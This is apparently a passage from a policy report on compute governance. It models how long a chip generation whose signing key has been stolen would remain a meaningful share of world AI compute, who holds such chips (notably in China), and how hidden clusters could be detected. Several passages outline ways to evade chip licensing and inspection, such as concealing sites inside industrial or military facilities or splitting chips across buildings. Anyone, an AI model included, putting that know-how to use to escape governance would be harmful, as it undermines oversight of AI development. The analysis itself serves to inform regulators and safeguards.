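*Splitwise* (2024), by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington, tested this idea. They measured Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and BLOOM (176 billion) on A100 and H100 servers. They also recorded the lengths and timing of requests to two Microsoft services, one for coding and one for conversation. They used these data to simulate clusters in which one group of servers did prefill and sent the KV cache over a fast network to another group, which did decode. Some clusters used a single type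 of GPU, while others used H100s for prefill and A100s for decode.

The researchers concluded that decode doesn't need the arithmetic speed of the latest GPUs. Their best designs delivered 1.4 times the throughput of conventional clusters at 20 percent lower cost, or 2.35 times the throughput for the same cost and power. These gains come mainly from separating prefill and decode, which can help even when all the chips are the same, so they don't isolate the benefit of mixing generations.

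It is also uncertain how well the results carry over to agents. The median coding prompt in the Microsoft data was about 1,500 tokens, compared with 88,000 in AgentX. Longer contexts mean larger caches to send and to store on the older chips. An A100 also compares much worse with a B300 than with an H100, since it has only a quarter of the B300's bandwidth.

Still, mixing chip generations could extend the useful life of an ungoverned one. An owner with a few new chips could use them for prefill and a large stock of old ones for decode. If the new chips were governed, their licenses might limit how much prefill they could do, but the old chips would still generate the answers outside any license. An owner with no new chips could split the work the same way between H100s and A100s. *Splitwise* simulated a setup close to this.

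## How fast does a generation's share of world compute shrink?

A generation's share of world compute falls even if all its chips keep working and stay in use, because other buyers keep adding new ones. Hopper made up more than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 and less than a quarter a year later. It is probably down to about 9 percent now.

### The formula

Suppose the manufacturer has stopped selling a generation. Its share of world compute after *t* years is

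*s*(*t*) = *s*₀ × (1 − *a*)^*t* / *g*^*t*

where *s*₀ is the starting share, (1 − *a*)^*t* is the fraction of the chips that still work at an attrition rate of *a*, and *g* is the factor by which the world's stock of compute grows each year. If a generation starts with 20 percent of world compute and loses 3 percent of its chips a year while the world's stock doubles annually, its share after three years is 20 × 0.913 / 8, or 2.3 percent.

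The share half-life is the time in which the share falls by half. Setting *s*(*t*) to half of *s*₀ and solving for *t* gives

half-life = ln 2 / (ln *g* − ln(1 − *a*))

which is about eleven and a half months in this example. The half-life doesn't depend on the starting share. It stays the same from year to year only if *g* and *a* do.

When the world's stock of compute grows quickly, chip failures hardly affect a generation's share of it. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, growth alone reduces that share as much as losing 62 percent of the generation's chips every year would. When Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's installed compute, it assumed that GPUs last five years on average, based on Titan's failures and the interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 training, which are both poor guides to ordinary wear. But total compute still grew 2.3-fold a year when it tried averages of three and nine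 years instead.

### How Epoch AI counts the world's chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many accelerators they have sold, so Epoch AI estimates sales mostly from revenue. For Nvidia, it takes each quarter's revenue from AI computing products, divides it among chip models using what executives said on earnings calls, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. If about three-quarters of that came from H100s and H200s at around $28,000 each, Nvidia sold about 2.7 million of them that year. Epoch AI then converts chip counts into H100-equivalents.

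Estimating the number of Google's chips takes more guesswork because Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, which reports its AI revenue but not how much of it comes from Google. Epoch AI estimates that amount and divides it by a likely price per chip, based on manufacturing costs plus Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates, which vary widely. It settled on about 800,000 chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000.

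Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low, based on the 90 percent intervals in its documentation. Company announcements provide some checks. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch AI's estimates were close for Hopper, at 4.3 million, and about 15 percent low for Blackwell, at 2.54 million. Its first estimate for Amazon was less accurate. It estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and Amazon then announced that it had 1.4 million.

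The totals leave out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and various startups, which Epoch AI thinks make up less than 10 percent of the world's stock. They also count chips when the manufacturer delivers them, which may be months before anyone switches them on, and don't subtract chips that have failed or been retired. Leaving in failed and retired chips matters little for now because most of the stock is new.

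An error in the starting share matters less than an error in the growth rate, which compounds. If the true starting share is 1.5 times the estimate, the share will fall to any given level only about five months later than predicted, assuming 2.6-fold annual growth. But over three years, growth of 2.2-fold a year cuts a generation's share by a factor of 11, while 3-fold growth cuts it by a factor of 27.

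### Hopper's decline

Dividing Huang's 4 million Hopper chips by the 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's first published total gives a simple estimate of 27 percent for Hopper's share of world compute in late 2025. If world compute keeps growing at the 2.6-fold annual rate Li found and no chips fail, that share drops to 10 percent after one year, 4 percent after two and 1.5 percent after three.

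Both starting numbers were too low. Epoch AI has since put cumulative sales through 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than half of them sold in 2025. Huang's figure leaves out the H800 and the H20, the Hopper chips that Nvidia made for China. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s, but each counts as only 0.15 of an H100. With both chips included, Epoch AI's quarterly sales table adds up to 4.65 million H100-equivalents of Hopper.

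Hopper's share at the end of 2025 was therefore about 23 percent. At the same growth rate, it would fall to 9 percent by the end of 2026, 3.4 percent by the end of 2027 and 1.3 percent by the end of 2028. Correcting the inputs changes the result by only a couple of months.

The data for 2025 fit the formula well. By the same sales table, Hopper had 56 percent of world compute at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. Growth alone would have cut Hopper's share to 19 percent, but Nvidia sold another 0.8 million H100-equivalents of Hopper that year, which brought the share to 23 percent.

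The growth rate has changed a lot. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An older trend fitted to sales from 2022 through 2025 gave 3.3-fold a year. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, a generation's share would halve in nine months. At 3.3-fold it would halve in seven months, compared with a little under nine months at 2.6-fold.

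A chip generation's sales fall before its share of data center compute does. IFP, a Washington think tank, reported that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025, although Nvidia had been selling more Blackwell than Hopper for most of a year. The list probably overstates Hopper's dominance, because some large Blackwell clusters were likely unfinished and others undisclosed. But a stolen Hopper key could still have unlocked the main chips in most of the largest known clusters.

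### Counting agentic work

For agentic inference, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index put the year's growth at 4.6-fold instead of 2.6-fold. Hopper's starting share of agentic capacity must have been below 27 percent, because that figure is a share of peak arithmetic and the index gives newer chips more weight. Putting 27 percent and 4.6 into the formula mixes the two units, so the resulting shares of 6 percent after one year, 1.3 percent after two and 0.3 percent after three are too high.

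The two growth rates allow a rough correction. In mid-2025 the world had about 12 million H100-equivalents, of which 3.5 million were Blackwell and 8.5 million were older or from other companies. Growth of 2.6-fold would bring the total to about 31 million. Suppose that everything added during the year was as good at agentic work as Blackwell, and that one H100-equivalent of this newer hardware does *k* times as much agentic work as one H100-equivalent of the rest. For agentic capacity to grow 4.6-fold,

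(8.5 + 22.7*k*) / (8.5 + 3.5*k*) = 4.6

which makes *k* roughly 4.5. At the end of 2025, about 9 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were newer hardware. Hopper's share of agentic capacity was then

4.65 / (11 + 4.5 × 9) ≈ 9 percent

or well under half its share of peak compute. From there, growth of 4.6-fold a year takes it to 2 percent after one year, 0.4 percent after two and 0.1 percent after three.

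The later figures are probably too low. Agentic capacity grew so fast partly because Blackwell went from a minority of the world's stock to most of it, and that can happen only once. Growth will stay near 4.6-fold only if Rubin and its successors bring similar jumps.

The next table also accounts for failures. It starts from the end of 2025, with Hopper at 23 percent of peak compute and 9 percent of agentic capacity, and assumes that the world totals of both keep growing at their recent rates.

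| Hopper chips lost each year | Half-life, peak compute | Share after 3 years | Half-life, agentic capacity | Share after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.6 months | 1.3% | 5.4 months | 0.09% |
| 3% | 8.4 months | 1.2% | 5.3 months | 0.08% |
| 9% | 7.9 months | 1.0% | 5.1 months | 0.07% |
| 30% | 6.3 months | 0.5% | 4.4 months | 0.03% |

Even a Hopper failure rate of 30 percent a year instead of 1 percent would lower Hopper's share of peak compute after three years only by as much as about 13 extra months of growth in world compute would. For a regulator estimating when an ungoverned generation will fail the share test, chip sales therefore matter more than failure rates, though failure rates still matter for the capability test.

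### Better chips or more money

The amount of compute the world buys each year depends on how much it spends on chips and how much compute each dollar buys (price-performance). Forecasts of a generation's share depend on which of the two has been growing, because price-performance comes from engineering and could keep improving through a slump, while spending growth can stop at any time.

Higher spending and better price-performance have both mattered, at different times. Epoch AI's quarterly figures, added up by year, show that spending on AI chips roughly tripled in 2024, while price-performance improved by 23 percent. The tripling slightly overstates the growth because the 2023 figures leave out several manufacturers. In 2025, spending rose by only about 63 percent, but price-performance improved by 91 percent as buyers switched to Blackwell.

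A generation's share doesn't fall smoothly because price-performance improves unevenly. It barely moved between early 2023 and mid-2024, when nearly everyone was buying the H100, and then roughly doubled each year. From 2023 through 2025, it rose an average of 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent.

Future gains will probably be smaller. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that price-performance has doubled about every 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s, or 32 percent a year. Some of the recent improvement also came from lower-precision arithmetic. The B300 costs more than the B200 and has the same 8-bit speed in Epoch AI's sales data, but it scores a third higher on price-performance because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to go below 4 bits.

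The mix of manufacturers also affects average price-performance. Epoch AI prices Google's TPUs at what Google pays to have them made, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit. By this measure, a TPU v6e offers almost six times as much computing per dollar as an H100. If Google buys more TPUs, the average rises even when the technology hasn't improved.

A gain of 1.4-fold a year, between the recent and long-run rates, is a reasonable guess. Energy efficiency has improved about as fast as price-performance, so a limit on new power supplies would slow compute growth in much the same way as a limit on spending.

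### If investment stopped growing

If companies stopped increasing their spending on chips, they would still add a great deal of compute every year, but the additions would be smaller relative to the existing stock. The formula with a constant *g* no longer works in this case. The share has to be calculated by adding up the chips:

share = Hopper's compute / (existing stock + everything added since)

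The simple estimate is 4 million Hopper chips in a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents. If that stock grew 2.6-fold in the previous year, the world added about 9.2 million H100-equivalents that year. With flat spending and no improvement in chips, it would add the same amount each year, and Hopper's share after one year would be 4 / 24.2, or 17 percent. If spending stayed flat but price-performance rose 1.4-fold a year, the first year's addition would be 12.9 million and the share would be 14 percent.

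An updated calculation starts from the end of 2026. If the world's compute has grown 2.6-fold from 20 million H100-equivalents a year earlier, it now totals about 52 million, including 32 million added this year. The table shows Hopper's share one, two and three years after each starting point, ignoring failures.

| What happens to new chips | From 27% in late 2025 | From 9% in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
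| World stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year | 10%, 4%, 1.5% | 3.4%, 1.3%, 0.5% |
| Spending stays flat, price-performance rises 1.4-fold a year | 14%, 9%, 6% | 5%, 3%, 2% |
| Spending and price-performance both stay flat | 17%, 12%, 9% | 5.5%, 4%, 3% |
| Nobody adds any chips | 27%, 27%, 27% | 9%, 9%, 9% |

The difference grows with time. On the recent trend, Hopper's share of world compute would fall from 9 percent to 1 percent in about two years and four months. If spending stayed flat and chips improved 1.4-fold each year, that fall would take about four and a half years. If chips didn't improve either, it would take 13 years, because the world's stock must double to halve Hopper's share, and each doubling would take twice as long as the one before.

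If a complete halt meant no new chips were added, a generation's share would change only because old and new chips fail at different rates. An older generation's share would probably fall slowly, since its chips are closer to wearing out.

Investment might well stop growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, five hyperscalers were on track to spend more than the cash their businesses bring in by the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding. Epoch AI also sees some signs that growth in chip sales has slowed since 2024, though the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin.

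More recent figures suggest the opposite. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second quarter. The third-quarter shipments had almost half as much computing power as all the H100s and H200s that Nvidia had sold by late 2025.

Governments could also stop the growth deliberately, by agreeing to slow AI development and limit how many new chips companies can make. Chip governance would be one way to enforce such an agreement. But the world's stock would then stop growing, so an ungoverned generation would keep its share. A lost key would therefore matter longest under the kind of agreement that depends most on the key being secure.

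### A generation still on sale

The analysis so far applies to a generation that the manufacturer has stopped selling. If a key leaks while the chips are still on sale, the generation's share of world compute can rise after the leak. The share rises whenever the generation makes up a larger fraction of new compute than of existing compute, which is normal in the first years after launch.

Epoch AI tracked each generation's share of Nvidia's total installed compute and found that a generation typically drops below half about four years after its introduction. Ampere, the A100's generation, rose from 4 percent in mid-2020 to 87 percent in late 2022, then fell to 21 percent two years later. Hopper rose from 3 percent in early 2023 to 77 percent at the end of 2024, the last quarter in the data. Reports in early 2025 that Hopper dominated Nvidia's fleet were based on that quarter. These are shares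 of Nvidia's compute only, so Hopper's share of the world total was lower.

Nvidia sells each generation for several years. It shipped A100s from June 2020 until around the end of 2023, and sold H100s and H200s from the autumn of 2022 to late 2025. Epoch AI expected more H200 sales to China in 2026. Generations overlap, so Nvidia was still selling A100s a year after the H100 came out.

Most sales also come well after launch. Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales peaked at about 790,000 chips in the third quarter of 2024, two years after launch. By the end of September 2023, a year after the first shipments, Nvidia had sold only 12 percent of the H100s and H200s it would sell by late 2025. If someone had stolen Hopper's signing key at that point, the number of chips it could unlock would have grown more than eightfold before sales ended.

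### A stolen Blackwell key

Blackwell shows what might happen with a larger generation. Suppose a thief steals Blackwell's signing key at the end of 2025 and nobody notices, so Nvidia keeps selling chips that accept the key.

Epoch AI's sales table stops partway through the last quarter of 2025, but its spending figures cover the rest. Together they suggest that Nvidia had sold about 8.7 million H100-equivalents of Blackwell by the end of the year, or 43 percent of world compute. Blackwell had been on sale for little more than a year, and its share was already larger than Hopper's.

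Blackwell's future sales are a guess based on Hopper's. Hopper supplied 53 percent of the world's new compute in 2024, the year before Blackwell largely replaced it, and 6 percent in 2025. The scenario assumes that Blackwell supplies half of new compute in 2026, when Rubin is only starting to sell, and 6 percent in 2027. Sales then end, so Blackwell would sell for about three years, as Hopper did. The table ignores chip failures. If 3 percent of the chips failed each year, the last row would be about a tenth lower.

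| End of year | World compute, in millions of H100-equivalents | Blackwell, in millions | Blackwell's share | Share if spending stays flat after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 8.7 | 43% | 43% |
| 2026 | 52 | 24.7 | 47% | 47% |
| 2027 | 135 | 29.7 | 22% | 28% |
| 2028 | 352 | 29.7 | 8% | 17% |
| 2029 | 914 | 29.7 | 3% | 11% |

A year after the theft, Blackwell's share is higher than when the key was stolen. It doesn't fall by half until around the end of the second year, and after that it declines with the usual half-life of just under nine months. In the last column, where spending stays flat and chips improve 1.4-fold a year, Blackwell still makes up a tenth of world compute four years after the theft.

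The world totals in the later rows may be unrealistic. Reaching 914 million H100-equivalents by 2029 would require 46 times as much compute as the world had at the end of 2025, and the money and electricity for that may not be available. The last column is there because the trend could break well before then.

If Nvidia discovered the theft at once and fused a new key into every Blackwell chip made from then on, the ungoverned stock would stay at 8.7 million chips. If world compute kept growing on its recent trend, the stock's share of it would be 17 percent at the end of 2026, 6 percent a year later and 2.5 percent at the end of 2028. Once sales had ended, the share would fall to any given level about 15 months sooner than if the theft went undetected. The lasting benefit is that the ungoverned stock would be less than a third as large.

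### Waiting for hardened chips

Changing the key works only if the rest of the design is sound. A thief who got the key by exploiting a flaw in the chip or in the way the manufacturer handles its keys could get the next one too. The manufacturer would then need a chip hardened against that attack. Estimates of the development time range from 18 months to four years.

A hardened chip also needs time to spread. Hopper took five quarters to go from 3 percent of Nvidia's installed compute to more than half, and Ampere took about as long, even though customers were eager to buy both. A chip whose main advantage was better enforcement of the rules might spread more slowly, unless it was also faster than the one it replaced or governments required it.

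In the worst case, every accelerator in the world is ungoverned on the day the hardened chip goes on sale, because the flaw affects all current designs or because other manufacturers' chips have no governance features. If everyone buys only hardened chips from then on, the ungoverned share falls as the world's stock of compute grows. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the share drops below 10 percent after 2.4 years and below 1 percent after 4.8 years.

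With development time included, the ungoverned share would fall below 10 percent 3.9 to 6.4 years after work on a hardened chip began, and below 1 percent after 6.3 to 8.8 years. These estimates are optimistic about how quickly buyers would switch. If spending also stopped growing when the hardened chip arrived, and chips improved 1.4-fold a year, the share would take nearly five years from that date to fall below 10 percent, instead of 2.4.

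The manufacturer could shorten the wait by halting sales of the flawed chips, which would keep the ungoverned stock from growing. But an 18-month halt would cost Nvidia about $650 billion in data-center sales at the latest quarterly rate, and its customers, already short of chips, would object. A government would probably have to order the halt, and would have to apply it to every manufacturer whose chips have the same flaw so that buyers didn't switch to another ungoverned chip.

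A cheaper measure would be to let sales continue but record the serial number, buyer and location of every flawed chip. Inspectors could use these records later, when the generation made up only a small share of world compute but some of its chips could still be used to break the rules. The records wouldn't restore control over the chips or reduce their share of world compute.

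## Who would hold the old chips, and how much would they depend on them?

A generation's share of world compute doesn't show who owns the chips. If an ungoverned generation makes up 2 percent of the world's compute and belongs mostly to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, regulators know where to find the chips. If a sanctioned country held the same chips, they could be a large part of its total compute.

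### Five companies own most of the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It divides Nvidia's sales among customers using analysts' estimates, the companies' capital spending and Nvidia's statements about how much of its revenue comes from its biggest buyers.

The five companies probably hold less than 71 percent of an Nvidia generation, because that figure includes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which Epoch AI assigns entirely to the companies that designed them. Epoch AI puts their share of Nvidia compute at around 60 percent. Their share of Hopper may be lower still, because the research firm Omdia estimated that they bought 1.2 million Hopper GPUs in 2024, or 44 percent of the 2.7 million that Epoch AI thinks Nvidia sold.

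If the five companies own 44 to 60 percent of the 4.3 million Hopper GPUs that Nvidia sold outside China, other owners have 1.7 to 2.4 million. CoreWeave had installed about 240,000 by the end of 2024, and Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 200,000 at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data center in Memphis. That leaves 1.3 to 2 million with dozens of smaller cloud companies, national AI projects, universities and smugglers. Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown.

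A broken key matters less at a company like Microsoft than at most of these smaller owners. Microsoft's data centers are too big to hide, and many employees would have to keep quiet about a secret training run. A regulator can order the company to admit inspectors or disconnect the affected chips, and can fine it for refusing. Microsoft also has many newer chips that still need licenses, so misusing a small part of its fleet would put most of its business at risk.

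Inspectors who find the chips still have to work out who is using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A tenant usually can't replace a GPU's firmware without the owner's help, so a stolen key is more useful to owners than to tenants. But an owner may know little about what its tenants are training, or may not want to say. For *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what percentage of their compute served companies based in China, and none would answer.

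Legal control also reassures only the government that has it. Under an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese officials might worry that the US government would tell American companies to break the rules. They couldn't rely on US courts to prevent that, and a compromised key would take away one of their ways to check compliance. For them, the problem is worse because five American companies hold 71 percent of the world's compute.

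### A holder who can't buy new chips

How much a country depends on an ungoverned generation can be written as

*d* = *s* × *h* / *q*

where *d* is the fraction of the country's compute that comes from that generation, *s* is the generation's share of world compute, *h* is the fraction of the generation that the country holds, and *q* is the country's own share of world compute.

Suppose the world has 100 million H100-equivalents and the ungoverned generation accounts for 2 million of them, or 2 percent. One country can't buy new chips and has only 3 million H100-equivalents in all. It has been collecting old chips from owners who were replacing theirs, and now holds half of the generation. Then

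*d* = 0.02 × 0.5 / 0.03 = 1/3

so a generation that looks negligible worldwide provides a third of this country's compute.

While the key was secure, the license issuer could have switched off that third, so the country had a much stronger motive to steal the key than a hyperscaler would. The theft frees 1 million H100-equivalents, 50 times the size of the hidden cluster from the first section.

The country's dependence on the old chips falls only as fast as the country adds others. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and the country's grows 1.4-fold, the old chips fall to 0.3 percent of world compute after two years but are still 17 percent of the country's. Their share halves in under nine months worldwide and in about two years inside the country. If the country can't add any chips, the old chips remain a third of its compute until they fail.

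### What China has

China is the most important real case, although it isn't completely cut off. It makes its own accelerators, and its companies rent foreign ones and buy smuggled ones. ChinaTalk estimated that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90 percent interval 1.8 to 4.8 million), including about 1 million in data centers abroad.

The table shows the chips inside China around the end of 2025. The figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips come from ChinaTalk. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the source for smuggled chips, and its estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is higher than ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI estimated that about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hopper, and that Hopper and Blackwell were about equally common among those smuggled in 2025.

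| Chips in China | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 700,000 | 35% |
| Blackwell, smuggled | 370,000 | 18% |
| Hopper, legal (H800 and H20) | 340,000 | 17% |
| Hopper, smuggled | 280,000 | 14% |
| Other Chinese-made chips | 205,000 | 10% |
| A100 and A800, mostly legal | 110,000 | 5% |
| AMD | 20,000 | 1% |

Nvidia sold the A800, an A100 with slower links between chips, in China alongside the H800. Both were legal to sell for only about a year, so China has fewer than 240,000 of the two combined.

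Hopper therefore made up about 30 percent of the compute inside China, compared with 23 percent worldwide. The difference is small, but counting in H100-equivalents understates how useful China's Hopper chips are. About 1.5 million of them are H20s, which have low arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk says an H20 may be better than an H100 for inference. If each H20 counted as a full H100, Hopper would provide more than half of the compute inside China.

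The smuggling estimate could also be far off, since its 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk says that Nvidia wouldn't service smuggled chips and that it's unclear how well other engineers could repair them.

### H200 exports in 2026

China added some H200s in 2026. The US government had agreed to let Nvidia sell them there if the chips passed through the United States and incurred a 25 percent tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries were arriving. US licenses were thought to allow each buyer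 up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

The trade then stopped soon after it became large. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in its third quarter and no longer ships them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At roughly $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. If all of those chips went to the mainland, China's Hopper stock would rise to about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

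How much China depends on Hopper now is harder to estimate, because the country also made and smuggled in other chips in 2026. Hopper makes up about 23 percent of China's onshore stock if that stock grew by half during the year, and 17 percent if it doubled. Both figures are well above Hopper's share of world compute, which has fallen to roughly 9 percent.

China would match the worked example only if its stock of compute stopped growing. On the recent trend, Hopper chips will fall to 2 percent of world compute around mid-2028. They would make up a third of China's compute then only if China had no more compute than at the end of 2025. This is unlikely for a country with its own chip industry, but a smaller country under sanctions could easily end up in that position.

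US policy may increase China's dependence on the old chips again. On November 19, 2026, a new rule took effect that requires a license to use advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. If Chinese companies lost all the foreign compute that ChinaTalk thinks they rent, the onshore Hopper chips would rise from 20 to 30 percent of the compute they can use, based on 2025 figures. A stolen Hopper key would then be more valuable to them, even though they had no more chips.

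But the policy could change. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of the export-control agency had recently been pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### What Huawei can replace

China would depend less on old Nvidia chips if Huawei could make enough of its own. One of the main obstacles is Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia, assuming it used only Chinese-made memory.

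If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and Nvidia keeps its present share, 1 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 would still be more than a million H100-equivalents, over half of the compute China had onshore at the end of 2025. Even a weak Huawei could therefore reduce China's dependence on Hopper considerably.

A large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia shows how far China lags in AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips and will have 141,000 by early 2028. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. China's Hopper chips have more than eight times Horinger's capacity in total.

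A stolen Nvidia key would make no difference at Horinger, because it wouldn't work on Huawei's chips. If Huawei's chips have no governance features that outsiders trust, inspectors have to monitor the site in some other way.

### Where chips go after the big data centers

There seems to be no public count of how many accelerators owners resell or scrap each year. Epoch AI's ownership estimates are based mainly on first sales, so a chip that Meta sold would normally still count as Meta's. Even for CoreWeave, which publishes a lot about its fleet, Epoch AI had to guess how many GPUs were retired. It assumed CoreWeave retired half of its 2022 GPUs during 2023, and that it would retire none in 2026 because demand for old ones was strong.

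Some old chips get new users without moving. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, while the newer Colossus 2 was expanding. Inspectors can easily follow this kind of transfer because the chips stay in the same building with the same owner.

Universities are also likely to end up with old chips, and research papers give some idea of which chips they use. Air Street Press counts the AI papers that mention each chip, projecting the 2026 totals from papers published by June 1. Papers mentioning the A100 rose 0.4 percent from 2025, to 15,327, while those mentioning the H100 or H200 more than doubled, to 9,823. V100 mentions fell 34 percent, P100 mentions fell 36 percent, and K80 mentions almost disappeared.

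The A100 was still Nvidia's most-cited data-center chip six years after its launch. Its share of papers mentioning Nvidia chips fell only from 38 to 34 percent in a year. But its generation's share of Nvidia's installed compute fell by about three-quarters in the two years to the end of 2024. Old chips seem to matter for much longer in research than in the industry as a whole.

Citations can't show whether the chips are second-hand. A university may have bought its A100s new in 2021 or may rent them from a cloud company. Papers also often appear long after the work is done. The drop in V100 citations doesn't prove that owners scrapped their V100s, because researchers may have moved to better chips, especially after Nvidia's newest software stopped supporting the V100.

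High rents also give cloud companies little reason to pass old chips on to universities. CNAS warned in May 2026 that academics could be priced out of the compute they need. It noted that Congress had approved $30 million for a national program that gives researchers computing power, in a year when the largest companies planned to invest around $690 billion.

### How traceable the old chips are

Public records account for only a small fraction of A100s. Air Street Press found 41,208 in the clusters it tracks. ChinaTalk puts China's legal purchases at about 198,000, and Epoch AI thinks those purchases made up 10 to 20 percent of all A100s sold before the 2022 export controls. That implies total sales of 1 to 2 million by then, so the tracked clusters contain at most about 4 percent of them. For Hopper, Air Street Press found 460,904 deployed GPUs, about 11 percent of the number sold outside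 China.

Operators of national supercomputers publish exact chip counts, but private companies often don't. Regulators could find out more than researchers about who holds old chips, because they can demand records that researchers never see. But those records get worse as chips age, and a chip that has passed through several small owners may leave no useful record.

The best evidence about chips changing hands comes from smuggling to China. Epoch AI found public allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It guessed that about a quarter of all such diversion becomes public, but thought the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Partly for that reason, its low and high estimates of the total differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 65 hidden clusters of 20,000 H100s.

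The largest cases involve companies rather than individual smugglers. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that was passing it on to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other roughly 50,000, and neither case proves how many chips reached China.

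Many small sellers share the trade inside China. Reporters in 2024 found 70 to 100 of them, many with only dozens of chips, although one described an order for 2,000. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal there, so these sellers could advertise openly.

Most of these chips were probably new or nearly new, and Nvidia or a server maker knew who had first bought them. Used chips should be harder to trace. A wave of sales from large data centers would put many more of them on the market, possibly just as regulators became less interested in the generation because its share of world compute was falling.

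### Power and space

Old chips need extra power and space, which makes a large stock of them harder to hide. The table shows what it takes to match the peak speed of 20,000 H100s. The power column is based on server power figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and includes networking and other computer equipment but not cooling.

| Chip | Number needed | Power | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
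| A100 | 63,000 | 59 MW | 7,900 eight-GPU servers |
| H100 | 20,000 | 29 MW | 2,500 eight-GPU servers |
| GB200 | 7,900 | 17 MW | 110 racks of 72 GPUs |

A hidden site with A100s would need about three and a half times as much power as one with GB200s. It would also need dozens of large transformers or one substation, and a way to remove the heat.

Outsiders can see some of this in satellite images. Epoch AI concluded that the first building at Horinger was running in June 2025 because images showed colored streaks over the cooling fans, a sign that the fans were spinning. Later images showed water vapor above the cooling towers. The building had an estimated 19,000 H100-equivalents and drew 42 megawatts, so it was about as powerful as the hidden cluster.

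But Horinger was built openly. Construction began with an official ceremony, and Epoch AI could check its images against company and government announcements. Finding an unannounced site is harder. A state could put one inside a steelworks or a military base, where heavy power use looks normal, or choose a cooling system without visible towers. Epoch AI's database of data centers covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, so more than half is unmapped even though few owners are trying to hide their sites.

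The old chips' extra power draw may also become less useful to inspectors over time. A 29-megawatt site stands out less as more companies build legitimate data centers of that size, and splitting the chips among ten buildings would cut the draw to about 3 megawatts per building.

Power use gives almost no protection against small-scale inference. A single server with eight A100s can run GLM 5.3 while drawing about 6.5 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

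## What could a small remaining share still train?

Training a large new model takes thousands of chips for months, though running an existing one may take only one server. An ungoverned generation can still supply that many chips after its share of world compute has become small. A hundred thousand H100s amount to about 2 percent of the Hopper compute Nvidia has sold and 0.2 percent of the world's compute today. In 100 days, they could do about 70 percent of the computation used in the largest publicly known training run.

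### How long chip designs stay at the frontier

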